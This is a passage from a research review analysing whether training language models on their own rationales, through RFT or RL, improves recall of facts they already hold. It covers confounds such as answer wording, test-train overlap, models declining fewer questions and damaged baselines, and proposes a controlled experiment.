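The new weights therefore contain no more information about the held-out answer than the old ones did, but training can still make that information much easier to retrieve.

The condition on $K$ fails if a test question asks for a trained fact in different words, or for something that follows from one. It also fails if the key reveals which answers are common, as on PopQA, where many questions have the same occupation or genre as their answer. If a test excludes these cases, any gain must come from better use of what the weights already contained, or from better phrasing.

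### Which wrong answers does RL repair?

The most detailed evidence on what changes for held-out facts comes from Yang and colleagues, whose models answered in a few words without a rationale. They took the held-out Natural Questions that each model had got wrong. They then counted how often the right answer appeared in 128 samples from the untrained model, and checked how many of these questions the model answered correctly after RL:

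| Correct answers in 128 samples before RL | Share repaired by RL |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6–13% |
| 9–16 | about 52% |
| 65 or more | about 84% |

The figure in the bottom row varies between models, from just over 62% to over 93%. The pattern on TriviaQA was similar.

RL thus mostly repairs the model's answers to questions it was already close to getting right. This is consistent with RL improving retrieval, but part of the pattern would appear after almost any training, because a small change to the weights can reverse the order of a right and a wrong answer that are nearly tied. Repair rates for the SFT models would show how much of the effect is due to RL, but Yang and colleagues report them only for RL. The rates also leave out questions that the model answered correctly before RL and wrongly afterwards.

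For the questions in the bottom row, the model gave the right answer in more than half of its samples, yet failed when it took the most probable token at each step. Perhaps it splits its correct answers among several wordings, so that a single wrong answer comes out ahead. Or it may favor a wording that the grader rejects. In either case, the model hardly needed help recalling the fact.

Yang and colleagues take the repairs in the top row as evidence of deeply buried knowledge. As the arithmetic of sampling showed, 128 failures don't establish that a model lacks a fact. The model can't have learned these answers from the answer key, because they removed test questions that shared a fact with the training set. Lucky guessing is also a weak explanation, because an easily guessed answer would probably have turned up in 128 samples. But training may have changed only the form of the answer. If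 a model always gave a year where the grader required a full date, all 128 samples would fail, and learning to give full dates would repair the question.

### Catching up with 256 samples

Yang and colleagues also compared pass@k before and after RL. With one or two samples, the trained models did about as well as the untrained ones did with 16 or 32. By 256 samples, the untrained models had nearly caught up. They conclude that RL mainly makes answers the model already gave, but rarely, more likely, rather than adding new facts.

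That is probably right about the test questions, but the design made it almost certain because RL had no source of new facts about them. The curves therefore can't show whether RL would have taught the model facts that the answer key did contain. Testing that would require comparing pass@k on the training questions before and after RL, preferably with facts the model couldn't have seen before.

The near tie at 256 samples also doesn't prove that the untrained model could reach the same answers. Some of the untrained model's correct answers will be lucky guesses, and the two models may have solved different questions.

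### The hardest questions taught the most

To find out which training questions produced the gain, Yang and colleagues sorted them by the same count of correct answers in 128 samples. They trained separate models on equally large subsets and measured how much of the full gain each subset recovered, averaged over three models and two datasets:

| Training questions | Correct in 128 samples | Share of the full gain |
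|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 0 | 83% |
| Intermediate | 3–64 | 70% |
| Easiest | 65 or more | 31% |
| Hardest and intermediate together | 0 or 3–64 | 100% |

A model trained only on the hardest questions, which made up about 18% of the full training set, improved 83% as much as a model trained on everything. Yang and colleagues say that these questions "drive" 83% of the gain, but the percentages for the three separate subsets add up to 184%, so they can't be contributions to a total.

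Training can start from a few rare successes, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Each run sampled 40 answers to every question, so even if each answer had only a 0.1% chance of being correct, 1,800 questions would produce about 72 correct answers. The average reward on the hardest questions rose steadily from almost nothing.

This rising reward doesn't show whether the model already held the facts. If the model produces a correct answer once in 1,000 tries, RL will reward it equally often whether the weights store the fact or the model is guessing. The model ends up answering the question in both cases, but it learns something new from the answer key only if it was guessing. The gain on held-out facts can't come from those new facts, though it may come from a retrieval habit that the model practised during training.

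### When successes are too rare

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how many rare successes RL needs. They trained small models (at most 85 million parameters) from scratch on text puzzles. In one puzzle, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, the best move is to switch to the hammer. Because they wrote the training games, they could set how often that switch appeared in them.

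RL samples a group of attempts at each problem. A group can teach the switch only if at least one attempt makes it and wins. If an attempt does so with probability $q_i$ on problem $i$, and each group has $N$ attempts, the expected number of useful groups over a run is

$$\sum_i \left[1-(1-q_i)^N\right].$$

This number, which one can calculate before training, predicted which of 400 runs would learn to switch. One run in ten learned it with about 10 useful groups, half with about 35, and nine in ten with about 80. When the switch was very rare, none of 90 runs learned it, and RL made it even rarer by rewarding the key. But when Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues gave RL four to eight times as many attempts at one of these rare switches, 15 of 20 runs learned it.

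A shortage of attempts can therefore look like a fixed limit on RL. The threshold of 35 applies to these puzzles, and nobody has tested whether a similar count predicts factual recall. Runs usually learned to switch on all nine of the puzzle's test rules or none of them, apparently because the rules share one skill. Facts aren't connected like that, since recalling one town's county doesn't reveal another's. But a way of retrieving facts could be shared, which might be how a few dozen successes on hard questions improve answers to thousands of others.

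Making more attempts would be a hopeless way for a model to learn facts that it lacks and cannot easily guess. In *From Memorization to Absorption*, Hou, An and colleagues (2026) set out to teach Qwen3-4B facts from documents it had no prior knowledge of. They point out that a model's samples often all fail on such facts, which gives GRPO no learning signal. They therefore add the correct answer to each group of samples as if the model had produced it. In a group with eight wrong samples, the average reward is then 1/9, so the correct answer gets a weight of +0.89 and each wrong one gets −0.11.

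Hou and colleagues also had to change how the correct answer enters the update. The usual correction for text the model didn't generate multiplies the update by the model's probability of producing that text, which is close to zero when the model lacks the fact. They drop the correction, so the step becomes ordinary SFT multiplied by the weight.

The model writes the questions and correct answers for this training while reading the documents. Hou and colleagues report that the method matches SFT on single facts and clearly beats it on questions that combine facts or require an inference. So self-written text can teach a model new facts if the model had access to them while writing. Rationalization works the same way, except that the model sees the marked option instead of a document.

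### The cost of teaching missing facts

Teaching a model facts it lacks can make it worse at recalling the ones it holds. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* for supervised fine-tuning of Google's PaLM 2-S on bare answers. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, taking one greedy answer and 16 random samples each time. If none of the 170 answers was right, they classed the fact as unknown. One such fact was which county Benedict is in, for which the model's answers included Louisiana and Texas.

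They divided the other facts by how often the greedy answer was right: always, sometimes, or never (with at least one correct random sample). Then they trained a model on each kind of fact and tested all of them on separate questions:

| Facts in the training set | Accuracy with early stopping | Accuracy after 50 passes | Always-right facts still recalled after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
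| Sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Right only in random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% |

The model learned unknown facts slowly, so stopping training early avoided most of the loss in accuracy. After 50 passes through the training data, the model trained only on unknown facts failed almost half of the test questions that the original model always got right. Across mixed training sets, each unknown fact the model learned lowered accuracy by about as much as each known fact raised it. Accuracy also fell on unrelated kinds of questions. For example, the model got worse at saying who founded a company after it learned new facts about where places are.

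Training worked best on facts that the model sometimes got right. After this training, the model recalled 69.9% of other such facts, compared with 60.1% after training on facts it always got right. This is consistent with the idea that training can teach retrieval, and that a model learns little about retrieval from questions it has already mastered.

The bottom of the table seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, since unknown facts were the worst training material here and their hardest questions were the best. The two groups defined these facts in almost the same way, by 170 and 128 failures. The results probably differ because the target text comes from different sources. SFT trains on the correct answer to every question, whether or not the model can produce it. RL gets nothing from a question until the model produces the answer itself, so it skips most facts that the model lacks and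 can't easily guess. On open questions, self-generation therefore offers some protection against learning missing facts, but rationalization removes it.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" in the training data. With half of the training facts unknown, this raised accuracy on the questions the model answered from 43.0% to 61.8%. But the model answered only 58.7% of all questions, so its correct answers fell from 43% to about 36% of the total.

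### Bad habits or interference?

Gekhman and colleagues suggested that training on unknown facts teaches a model to give answers that aren't based on what it knows. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) instead propose that learning new facts damages similar facts already in the weights.

They first repeated the effect with Qwen2.5-1.5B. When they trained it on equal numbers of known and unknown facts, its accuracy on held-out known facts reached 93% and then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown ones. Without the unknown facts, accuracy stayed high. They then taught the model invented facts about two kinds of names. Training on plausible city names such as "Bergadena" led to errors about real cities such as Milan, while training on random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb42" did almost no damage, even with a million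 new facts. If the errors came from a general habit of answering without basis, training on the random identifiers should have caused them too.

This is good evidence for interference, but a habit of answering without any basis could also depend on the kind of name. A model might learn to answer this way when a question looks like an ordinary one about a city, but not when it contains a string of random characters. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a related effect from earlier work, in which newly learned answers become more likely even in irrelevant contexts, and treats it as overgeneralization.

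Kaplan and colleagues prevented most of the damage by penalizing the model for moving away from the answers it gave after one pass over known facts. The model still learned the new facts, but the drop on old ones shrank from about 15 points to 2. Training on a model's own samples might have some of the same benefit, since the targets are already close to what the model would write, but their experiments don't test this.

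### Training on unchecked answers

Replacing human-written answers with the model's own might avoid training it on facts it lacks. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues tested this in *Stick to What You Know* (2026) with Qwen3-4B, using 3,468 prompts from a collection of human conversations. One method, FLAME, replaces the human answer to each factual prompt with an unchecked one from the base model. Another, Evidence Rewrite, also starts from the model's own answers but removes claims that Wikipedia doesn't support.

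Recall Rewrite keeps the human answers but removes claims that the base model can't consistently recall. For each claim, another model writes five questions, and the base model answers each twice. The claim stays if at least two questions get a supporting answer and at most two get a contradicting one.

Becker and colleagues then asked the trained models for biographies of 500 people and checked each claim against Wikipedia. The counts of unsupported claims here follow from their published counts and percentages:

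| Training answers | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 4 |
| The model's own, unchecked (FLAME) | 5,066 | about 9,830 | 6 |
| The model's own, checked (Evidence Rewrite) | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 6 |
| Human-written, recalled claims only (Recall Rewrite) | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 252 |

Unchecked self-generated answers didn't help. On a second test, which covered a wider range of subjects, the share of supported claims was 73.0% with FLAME and 76.6% with human-written answers. A base model generates many false claims, and training on them may reinforce its tendency to produce them. Training on STaR's rationales carries the same risk, since STaR's filter checks only the final answer.

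Recall Rewrite reduced unsupported claims by more than three quarters, but it also halved the supported ones and made the model refuse to write half of the biographies. The biographies the model did write contained about ten supported claims each, the same as those from the model trained on human answers, while unsupported claims fell from about 18 to 8 per biography. Some of that improvement comes from refusing to write about obscure people. Becker and colleagues found that almost all the refusals were for people about whom the ordinary model had made false claims.

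Recall Rewrite doesn't train on self-generated answers, so its success isn't evidence for self-training. It does support the view that training works best when it asks for facts the model can recall. To test this more directly, Becker and colleagues varied the share of known facts in the training answers while keeping the number of refusals the same:

| Known share of the factual claims | Supported share in biographies | Refusals |
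|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 4 |

Raising the share of unknown claims from none to half made almost no difference, unlike the steady relationship that Gekhman and colleagues found. All three models trained on the same 302 refusals, but only the one trained without unknown claims learned to refuse often. Perhaps a model learns when to refuse only if its other training examples don't reward guessing.

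### Conclusions that follow from held facts

A model can also learn a fact that was in neither its training text nor its weights, if the fact follows from others stored in the weights. For example, a rationale can conclude that Carol is Bob's grandmother because she is his mother's mother, and fine-tuning on it may store that conclusion. The weights already implied the conclusion, but after fine-tuning the model may be able to give it without working it out.

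*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) describes a training method based on this idea. The model writes a statement, then others that follow from it or contradict it. It estimates how likely each one is to be true, and a program picks the most probable logically consistent combination. The model then trains on the result, without an answer key.

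As an invented example, suppose a model gives a 60% chance that Charlie Chaplin lived in the 21st century. It gives 20% to a consequence, that he was alive after 1999, and 90% to a contradicting statement, that he died in 1977. If the original statement is true, the consequence must be true and the contradiction false, which has a score of

$$0.6\times0.2\times0.1=0.012.$$

If the original statement is false, the best combination scores

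$$0.4\times0.8\times0.9=0.288.$$

The program therefore marks the original statement as false, although the model assigned it more than a 50% chance of being true when judging it alone. The correction comes from other information already in the model.

Akyürek and colleagues also give conditions under which training on related questions must help, in a simplified version without the consistency check. The trained model answers a question $q$ as the original would, on average, after seeing a related question and the answer it had generated for it. If those earlier answers are right with probability at least $p^*$, then

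$$p_{\text{new}}(\text{correct}\mid q)\;\ge\;p^*\times\mathbb{E}\left[p_{\text{old}}(\text{correct}\mid q,\ \text{a correct related answer})\right].$$

Training therefore doesn't lower accuracy if a correct related answer multiplies the chance of success by at least $1/p^*$. For example, if 80% of the related answers are right, a right one has to raise a 40% chance of success to at least 50%. This also explains why the method can fail on subjects the model often gets wrong.

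On CREAK, the true-or-false test, Llama-2-7B scored 71.7% with a few worked examples and 83.5% after training on its own statements, checked for consistency. Training without the consistency check gave 77.5%. Training only on the original statements, without consequences or contradictions, gave 80.0%. The uncertainty in these scores is about 3 to 5 points, so the difference between 80.0% and 83.5% may be chance. On 250 pairs of similar statements with opposite answers, these two models scored even closer together, at 72.2% and 73.0%. Much of the gain may therefore come from practice at judging statements, or from calling fewer of them true.

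The results are clearer when the starting facts come from outside the model. Akyürek and colleagues trained a model on sentences such as "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence" and then asked it for Karen Lawrence's child. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored 2.2% on these reversed questions. When it also trained on conclusions it had drawn from each sentence, it scored 48.3%, although accuracy in the original direction fell from 95.3% to 87.9%. The method helped much less on two sets of descriptions, raising the reversed scores from 3.7% to 10.7% and from 3.0% to 15.7%.

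Some conclusions need both a new fact and one the model already holds. If a model learns that the British prime minister is now Rishi Sunak, it should also change its answer about the prime minister's wife. On questions like this about ten invented changes, ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.7%. The score rose to 41.7% when the model first recalled related facts and then trained on the conclusions it drew from them. With 1,000 changes, the best version scored only 15.4%, compared with 4.1% for ordinary fine-tuning.

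This approach takes advantage of models' ability to do more with text in the prompt than with text they were trained on. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning generalizes much less well to reversals and syllogisms than putting the same facts in the prompt. Akyürek and colleagues have the model draw conclusions from text in the prompt, then train it on those conclusions.

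A model may recall a fact correctly and still be poor at drawing new conclusions from it. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) examined which known facts a model can build on when it learns new ones. How easily a simple linear function could read a fact from the model's hidden states was a better predictor than whether the model could recall the fact.

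## What else could produce the gain, and which experiment would rule it out?

A model can score higher on held-out facts without retrieving more of them. It may have learned to phrase its answers acceptably, to stop declining questions, or to write more before answering. It may also seem improved only because researchers compare it with a model that training has damaged, or because the test facts weren't really held out. These explanations account for a large part of some published gains, and none of the main studies rules out all of them.

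### How much of the gain is wording?

Subtracting the lenient gain of Ma and Hewitt's RL-trained model from its exact-match gain gives a rough measure of how much of the improvement was wording:

| Test | Gain by exact match (points) | Gain by lenient score (points) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 27.1 | 9.9 | 17.2 |
| Natural Questions | 12.2 | 4.2 | 8.0 |
| HotpotQA | 9.5 | 2.1 | 7.4 |
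| SimpleQA | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

On every test, at least 60% of the exact-match gain comes from changes in wording. The subtraction probably understates this share. Before RL, about 61% of the model's correct TriviaQA answers matched a reference exactly, and afterwards 91% did. If that figure had stayed at 61%, better recall would have raised the exact-match score by only 6 points, so wording accounts for the other 21.

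Static RFT shows no such effect. Its TriviaQA gain was 2.3 points by exact match and 3.7 by the lenient score. This makes sense because RFT trained the model on answers in the untrained model's own wording, while RL gave an exact match twice the reward of a longer correct answer. The problem therefore comes from the reward, not from self-generated text itself.

The two scores can move in opposite directions. When Ma and Hewitt added "think step-by-step" to the RL-trained model's prompt, its lenient score on Natural Questions rose by 1.6 points and its exact-match score fell by 3.1. Anyone who looked only at exact match would conclude that the prompt made recall worse.

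Lenient scoring can also bias the comparison. It still marks a right answer wrong if the answer uses a name missing from the reference list, and a model can learn which names the list tends to include. Conversely, a whole sentence is more likely than a bare name to match by accident, which may inflate the untrained model's score. A grader that compares meanings can also be biased. The one that Yang and colleagues used rejected far more correct answers before RL than after. The best control is to have people grade a sample from each model without knowing which model wrote which answer. Grading 500 answers per model instead of 100 would cut the uncertainty about such a bias by more than half.

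### Beating a damaged model

Researchers often measure the value of rationales against SFT on bare answers. That comparison is misleading if the SFT made the model worse.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, show how large the damage can be. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on four-option medical exam questions, using the correct option and an explanation as the target text. The model got slightly better at medicine, but its exact-match score on a set of TriviaQA questions fell from 63.1% to 43.8%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same facts barely changed. The model apparently still held most of the facts but no longer produced them in a form that exact-match scoring accepted.

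They then read 300 of the trained model's answers to questions that only the untrained model had got right. Of these answers, 77.3% were too long or in the wrong format, and adding four worked examples to the prompt corrected 90% of the 300. Such errors aren't surprising after training on explanations, but the result doesn't carry over directly to SFT on bare trivia answers. Ma and Hewitt's answer-only model scored 21.6% by exact match and 26.2% when a longer answer could also count, so wording can explain only about 5 points of its shortfall.

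Chen and colleagues also tested a remedy, which shows how a method can beat SFT just by doing less harm. During the medical training, they penalized the model for moving away from its original predictions on Wikipedia passages, after filtering out passages that contained test questions or answers. The penalty gave the model no practice at answering trivia. On the full TriviaQA test, the exact-match scores were 65.0% before the medical training, 44.0% after ordinary SFT and 51.6% with the penalty. A paper that left out the first score could report a gain of almost 8 points, even though the model had lost 13. Ordinary training on the same passages lowered the score further, to 32.9%, so the extra text wasn't what helped.

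Training on a model's own outputs may offer similar protection. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on others. One method was SFT on reference answers. Another was static RFT on the model's own reasoning, with "I don't know" as the target conclusion when none of 256 samples was right. These are the shares of Natural Questions that the models answered correctly without access to documents:

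| Model | Untrained | SFT on answers | RFT on own reasoning | RFT's lead over SFT (points) | RFT's change from untrained (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9% | 30.8% | 40.4% | +9.6 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7% | 25.3% | 28.9% | +3.6 | +1.2 |

Avoiding the harm SFT does accounts for all of RFT's lead over SFT for Llama and two thirds of it for Qwen. Part of that harm may be that SFT taught the models to stop reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, SFT cut accuracy from 83.0% to 16.3%, while RFT left it at 79.5%. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) describes earlier work in which training on only the answers to a few tasks made models struggle with new tasks, and adding rationales reduced the problem.

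The obvious control is to compare every trained model with the untrained one, tested in the same way. Ma and Hewitt's gains hold up in this comparison, since both static RFT and RL beat the untrained model. STaR's lead over answer-only training is harder to judge. GPT-J could barely handle the five-option format before training, so we can't tell from its starting score whether answer-only training damaged anything. The same doubt applies to Zhang and colleagues' SFT model, which got only two of 208 questions right. A fairer baseline would add a penalty like Chen and colleagues' to the answer-only training.

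### Are the test facts really new?

Standard trivia datasets have many questions and answers that appear in both the training and test sets. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) checked 1,000 test questions from each of three datasets by hand. About a third of those in TriviaQA and Natural Questions reworded a training question. For example, "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" is in the test set, and "who does max voice in a goofy movie" is in the training set. In addition, 72% of test answers in TriviaQA and 64% in Natural Questions are also answers to training questions.

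This matters a great deal for closed-book models. T5-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model that its developers had fine-tuned on Natural Questions, scored as follows:

| Test questions | Correct |
|---|---|
| Reworded training questions | 77.2% |
| New questions whose answer appears in training | 22.2% |
| New questions with new answers | 9.4% |
| All | 36.6% |

About 25 of the 36.6 points come from the repeated questions. A program that found the most similar training question and returned its answer scored 26.7%. Scores fall down the table partly because answers that never appear in training tend to be obscure. Even so, a benchmark score from such a model is weak evidence of the knowledge it held before fine-tuning.

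These figures give a rough upper limit on how much overlap could have helped Ma and Hewitt's model on TriviaQA. RL used about 40,000 questions, roughly half of the training set. If the overlap in their data is similar, around 17% of the test questions repeat a fact from RL training. Before RL, the model presumably failed about 40% of those, so learning all of them would account for 7 of the 9.9 points gained. The real contribution is probably much smaller, because the model saw each question about once during RL and could learn an answer only after producing it. Overlap is much less of a concern for the 4.2-point gain on Natural Questions.

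Yang and colleagues removed repeated facts, and Lewis and colleagues' counts make it possible to check whether they removed enough. A repeated question in Natural Questions has 2.8 matching training questions on average. Yang and colleagues trained on about an eighth of the training set, so the chance that at least one match ended up in their sample is roughly

$$1-\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{2.8}\approx 0.31.$$

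Multiplying this by the 32.5% of test questions with a match predicts an overlap of about 10%. Yang and colleagues removed 310 of the 3,610 test questions, or 8.6%, so their filter seems to have worked about as well as one could hope. Shared answers remain a problem, but splitting the questions by relation largely prevents them.

Test questions can also leak into pre-training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that 85% of the test examples in OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, had leaked into the base model ERNIE-5.5-Flash. Such a leak also raises the score before fine-tuning, so it doesn't create a gain by itself. But fine-tuning might help a model recite a memorized test question without helping it use the same fact elsewhere. Testing the model on reworded questions would reveal this.

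### Answering more often

RL with a right-or-wrong reward teaches a model not to decline questions. Suppose its best guess has a probability p of being right. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, guessing earns p on average and declining earns nothing, so guessing always pays. If a wrong answer instead costs 1 and declining costs nothing, guessing earns

$$p-(1-p)=2p-1,$$

which is positive only when p is above one half. Ma and Hewitt's reward and Yang and colleagues' reward are both of the first kind, and neither study reports how often its models declined before and after training.

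Wei and colleagues do report enough to work this out. Their right-or-wrong version of RL nearly eliminated declining. These results are for questions without documents:

| Model and test | Correct, before → after | Declined, before → after | Attempts that were right, before → after | Success on new attempts that would explain the whole gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, CRAG | 30.6% → 35.3% | 21.3% → 0.2% | 39% → 35% | 22% |
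| Llama, CRAG | 40.1% → 42.8% | 15.4% → 0% | 47% → 43% | 18% |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 27.7% → 31.9% | 12.2% → 0.3% | 32% → 32% | 35% |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 43.9% → 47.4% | 6.9% → 0% | 47% → 47% | 51% |
| Qwen, HotpotQA | 24.6% → 34.1% | 14.7% → 0.6% | 29% → 34% | 67% |

The last column gives the share of newly attempted questions the model would need to get right to account for the gain, assuming nothing changed on questions it already attempted. On CRAG, that share is about one in five, which is plausible for questions the model had been unsure about. The CRAG gains may therefore come entirely from answering more often, even though CRAG was the training dataset.

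Qwen would need to get two thirds of its new attempts on HotpotQA right, more than twice its earlier success rate, for greater willingness to answer to explain the whole gain. Most of that gain must have another source, such as better recall or better use of several facts together. Natural Questions falls in between. The models probably improved a little there as well as becoming more willing to answer, because their success rate on all attempts stayed almost the same, and the questions models decline are usually the ones they find harder.

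When Wei and colleagues gave declining a neutral reward instead, the same Qwen model attempted only about half of Natural Questions and got about half of those right. It answered 23.5% of all the questions correctly, less than before training. The two RL runs started from the same weights and ended 8 points apart, and much of that gap reflects how often the models answered. *DeclineCraft* (2026) shows the same effect in models that other researchers had fine-tuned to decline when unsure. With retrieved documents in the prompt, one such model's accuracy on answerable questions was 24.5%, compared with 57.9% for its baseline. The two were about equally accurate on the questions they attempted.

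Declining fewer questions could explain Ma and Hewitt's gain on Natural Questions. If the untrained model declined 12% of the questions, the trained one declined none, and both were right equally often when they answered, the score would rise from 30.7% to 34.9%, which matches the published gain. Their prompt doesn't invite the model to decline, so 12% may be too high, but one of their examples suggests a related change. When asked for Canada's first woman Prime Minister, the untrained model replied that Canada had never had one, while the trained model correctly answered Kim Campbell. The trained model may have recalled the fact better, or it may have learned from thousands of trivia questions that there is always an answer.

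The prompt also strongly affects how often a model declines to answer. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini declined more than 80% of questions when told to answer only if sure. They recommend reporting right, wrong and declined answers together. Requiring every model to answer every question is a stricter control, because it makes the number of attempts equal.

The gain could still come from better guessing. A model might learn that trivia questions about nineteenth-century novels usually have a famous author as the answer. To measure this, researchers need questions about facts the model certainly lacks, because any improvement on those comes from better guessing.

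### Writing more before the answer

Ma and Hewitt's RL-trained model wrote 15% more than the untrained one on Natural Questions, 17% more on HotpotQA and 19% more on SimpleQA. Since even meaningless filler improved Gemini's recall, some of the gain could come from the extra tokens alone.

Longer output probably contributes little to the 4.2-point gain. On Natural Questions, length increased only from 91 to 104 tokens. Zhao and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-20b, the model that Ma and Hewitt trained, at different levels of reasoning effort. When it wrote more than eight times as much on SimpleQA, its accuracy did not consistently improve, and its share of wrong answers rose by 25 points.

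On TriviaQA, the RL-trained model and the static RFT model wrote about the same amount. The comparison is a little less secure on Natural Questions, where the RL-trained model wrote 10% more, and the extra length could explain some of the difference. Researchers could test this by giving every model the same number of tokens before its answer, cutting long rationales short and padding short ones with filler.

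### An experiment that separates the explanations

A cleaner experiment would train several copies of one model on the same questions, changing only the text that comes with the answers.

1. **Sort the facts.** Researchers first test which facts the model holds, for example by checking whether it can complete the article that states them. They also measure how often it produces each one when asked directly. For missing facts, they use events from after the model's training, with the same kinds of question.
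2. **Separate training from testing.** The training questions cover only held facts. The test questions use different relations, new wordings and, as far as possible, different answers. The researchers measure the starting scores again with fresh samples, so that lucky or unlucky answers during sorting don't count as change.
3. **Sample and filter.** In every round, each copy answers the training questions with a rationale, and the trainer keeps an equal number of correct outputs for the same questions.
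4. **Change the training text.** One copy trains on its rationales and answers. A second trains on the same answers with the rationales deleted. A third trains on each answer after a rationale from an unrelated question, so that the Volvo bus might follow a paragraph about Oasis. A fourth trains on the answer first and the rationale afterwards.
5. **Test every copy, and the untrained model, both ways.** Each answers once with a rationale and once without. All of them must give an answer, and all get the same number of tokens when they write first.
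6. **Grade leniently.** People check a sample from every copy and every type of test.

The third copy trains on mismatched rationales because there is no other way to match the amount of data. If a rationale has 100 tokens and an answer has three, a copy that trains on bare answers sees only 3% as much text from the same number of examples. Adding more examples would give it more practice at answering. Mismatched rationales keep the number of examples and tokens equal and remove only the connection between the reasoning and the answer. They could also do harm by teaching the model to ignore what it has just written, so this copy must also be compared with the model before fine-tuning. The text around the examples must match too, because STaR's lead over answer-only training nearly vanished without worked examples in the training text.

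The fourth copy gives its answer before its rationale, so the researchers can stop it after the answer and fairly test its recall without a rationale. A model that has always reasoned first may do badly when it has to answer immediately, just because the format is unfamiliar. *SCOTT* (2023) calls the answer-first order post-rationalization and points out that the rationale then can't affect the model's decision. If the fourth copy recalls more than the one trained on answers alone, training on the rationales must have changed how the model recalls facts directly.

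The table below shows what each explanation predicts. **All the numbers are invented.** They are based on a hypothetical untrained model that recalls 40% of held facts with a rationale and 30% without one, and correctly guesses 5% of missing facts. The last column is for the copy that trained on its own rationales and writes one during the test.

| Explanation | Own rationales, tested with | Own rationales, tested without | Bare answers, tested with | Bare answers, tested without | Mismatched, tested with | Missing facts |
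|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training does nothing | 40 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 40 | 5 |
| The model writes better cues | 50 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 40 | 5 |
| Rationales also improve direct recall | 50 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 40 | 5 |
| Any practice at answering improves recall | 50 | 40 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 5 |
| The model guesses better | 46 | 37 | 46 | 37 | 46 | 15 |
| The model writes more (length not fixed) | 50 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 50 | 5 |
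| Rationales only prevent harm | 40 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 40 | 5 |

Rationales beat bare answers by 10 points in both kinds of test whether they improve direct recall or only prevent harm. The untrained model's scores distinguish these two explanations. So does the mismatched column, because a copy's own rationales beat mismatched ones if they improve recall, but not if they only prevent harm. Better cues and longer rationales give the same results except in the mismatched column. Practice at answering, which can include simply getting used to the form of the question, gives similar results to better guessing except on the missing facts.

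The guessing row has smaller gains on held facts because a lucky guess helps only on questions that the model would otherwise fail. If accuracy on missing facts rises from $M_0$ to $M_1$, and the model starts with accuracy $H_0$ on held facts, the expected gain from guessing on held facts is about

$$\frac{M_1-M_0}{1-M_0}\,(1-H_0).$$

With the invented numbers, this is 10/95 of 60 points, or about 6. Subtracting it from the observed gain gives an estimate of how much recall improved. The correction assumes that facts the model holds and facts it lacks are equally easy to guess, so the questions about both should be of the same kinds.

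The table has no row for better wording because the grading has to account for it. Testing the model on facts it lacks can't detect a gain from wording, since better wording doesn't help when the model doesn't have the right answer.

Real results would probably mix several rows, so the test needs to be large enough to detect differences of a few points. If exactly one of two copies is right on a fifth of $n$ questions, the standard error of the gap in their accuracy is about $\sqrt{0.2/n}$. For 2,000 held facts, that is 1 point, so a gap of 3 points would be clearly detectable. Each copy would also need several training runs, because two runs of the same method can produce different results.

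### Which parts exist already?

Existing studies cover about half of the basic comparison. The figures are for TriviaQA. They aren't comparable between the two studies, which used different models and graders:

| Training | Tested without a rationale | Tested with a rationale |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ma and Hewitt: 45%; Yang and colleagues: 49–64% | Ma and Hewitt: 60%; Yang and colleagues also tested this |
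| Bare answers | Ma and Hewitt, SFT: 25–26%; Yang and colleagues, RL: 60–70% | Not tested |
| Own rationales | Not tested | Ma and Hewitt, static RFT: 64%; RL: 70% |
| Mismatched rationales | Not tested | Not tested |

Huang and colleagues studied models that stopped writing their thoughts, and Zhu and colleagues ran a test with meaningless tokens. Both studies come close to filling some of the empty cells, but neither was designed to test factual recall. Neither Ma and Hewitt nor Yang and colleagues tested their trained models on facts that the models certainly lacked.

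One of the empty cells, the RL-trained model's score without a rationale, would take little work to fill. Ma and Hewitt have published their weights, code and evaluation logs, and they already have a method for making a model skip its rationale. If the RL-trained model scores clearly higher without a rationale than the untrained model did, RL improved its direct answers and not just its rationales. If it scores the same, the gain depends on the rationale it writes before answering. Anyone could also use the logs to check how often each model declined to answer and which TriviaQA test questions repeat a training question.
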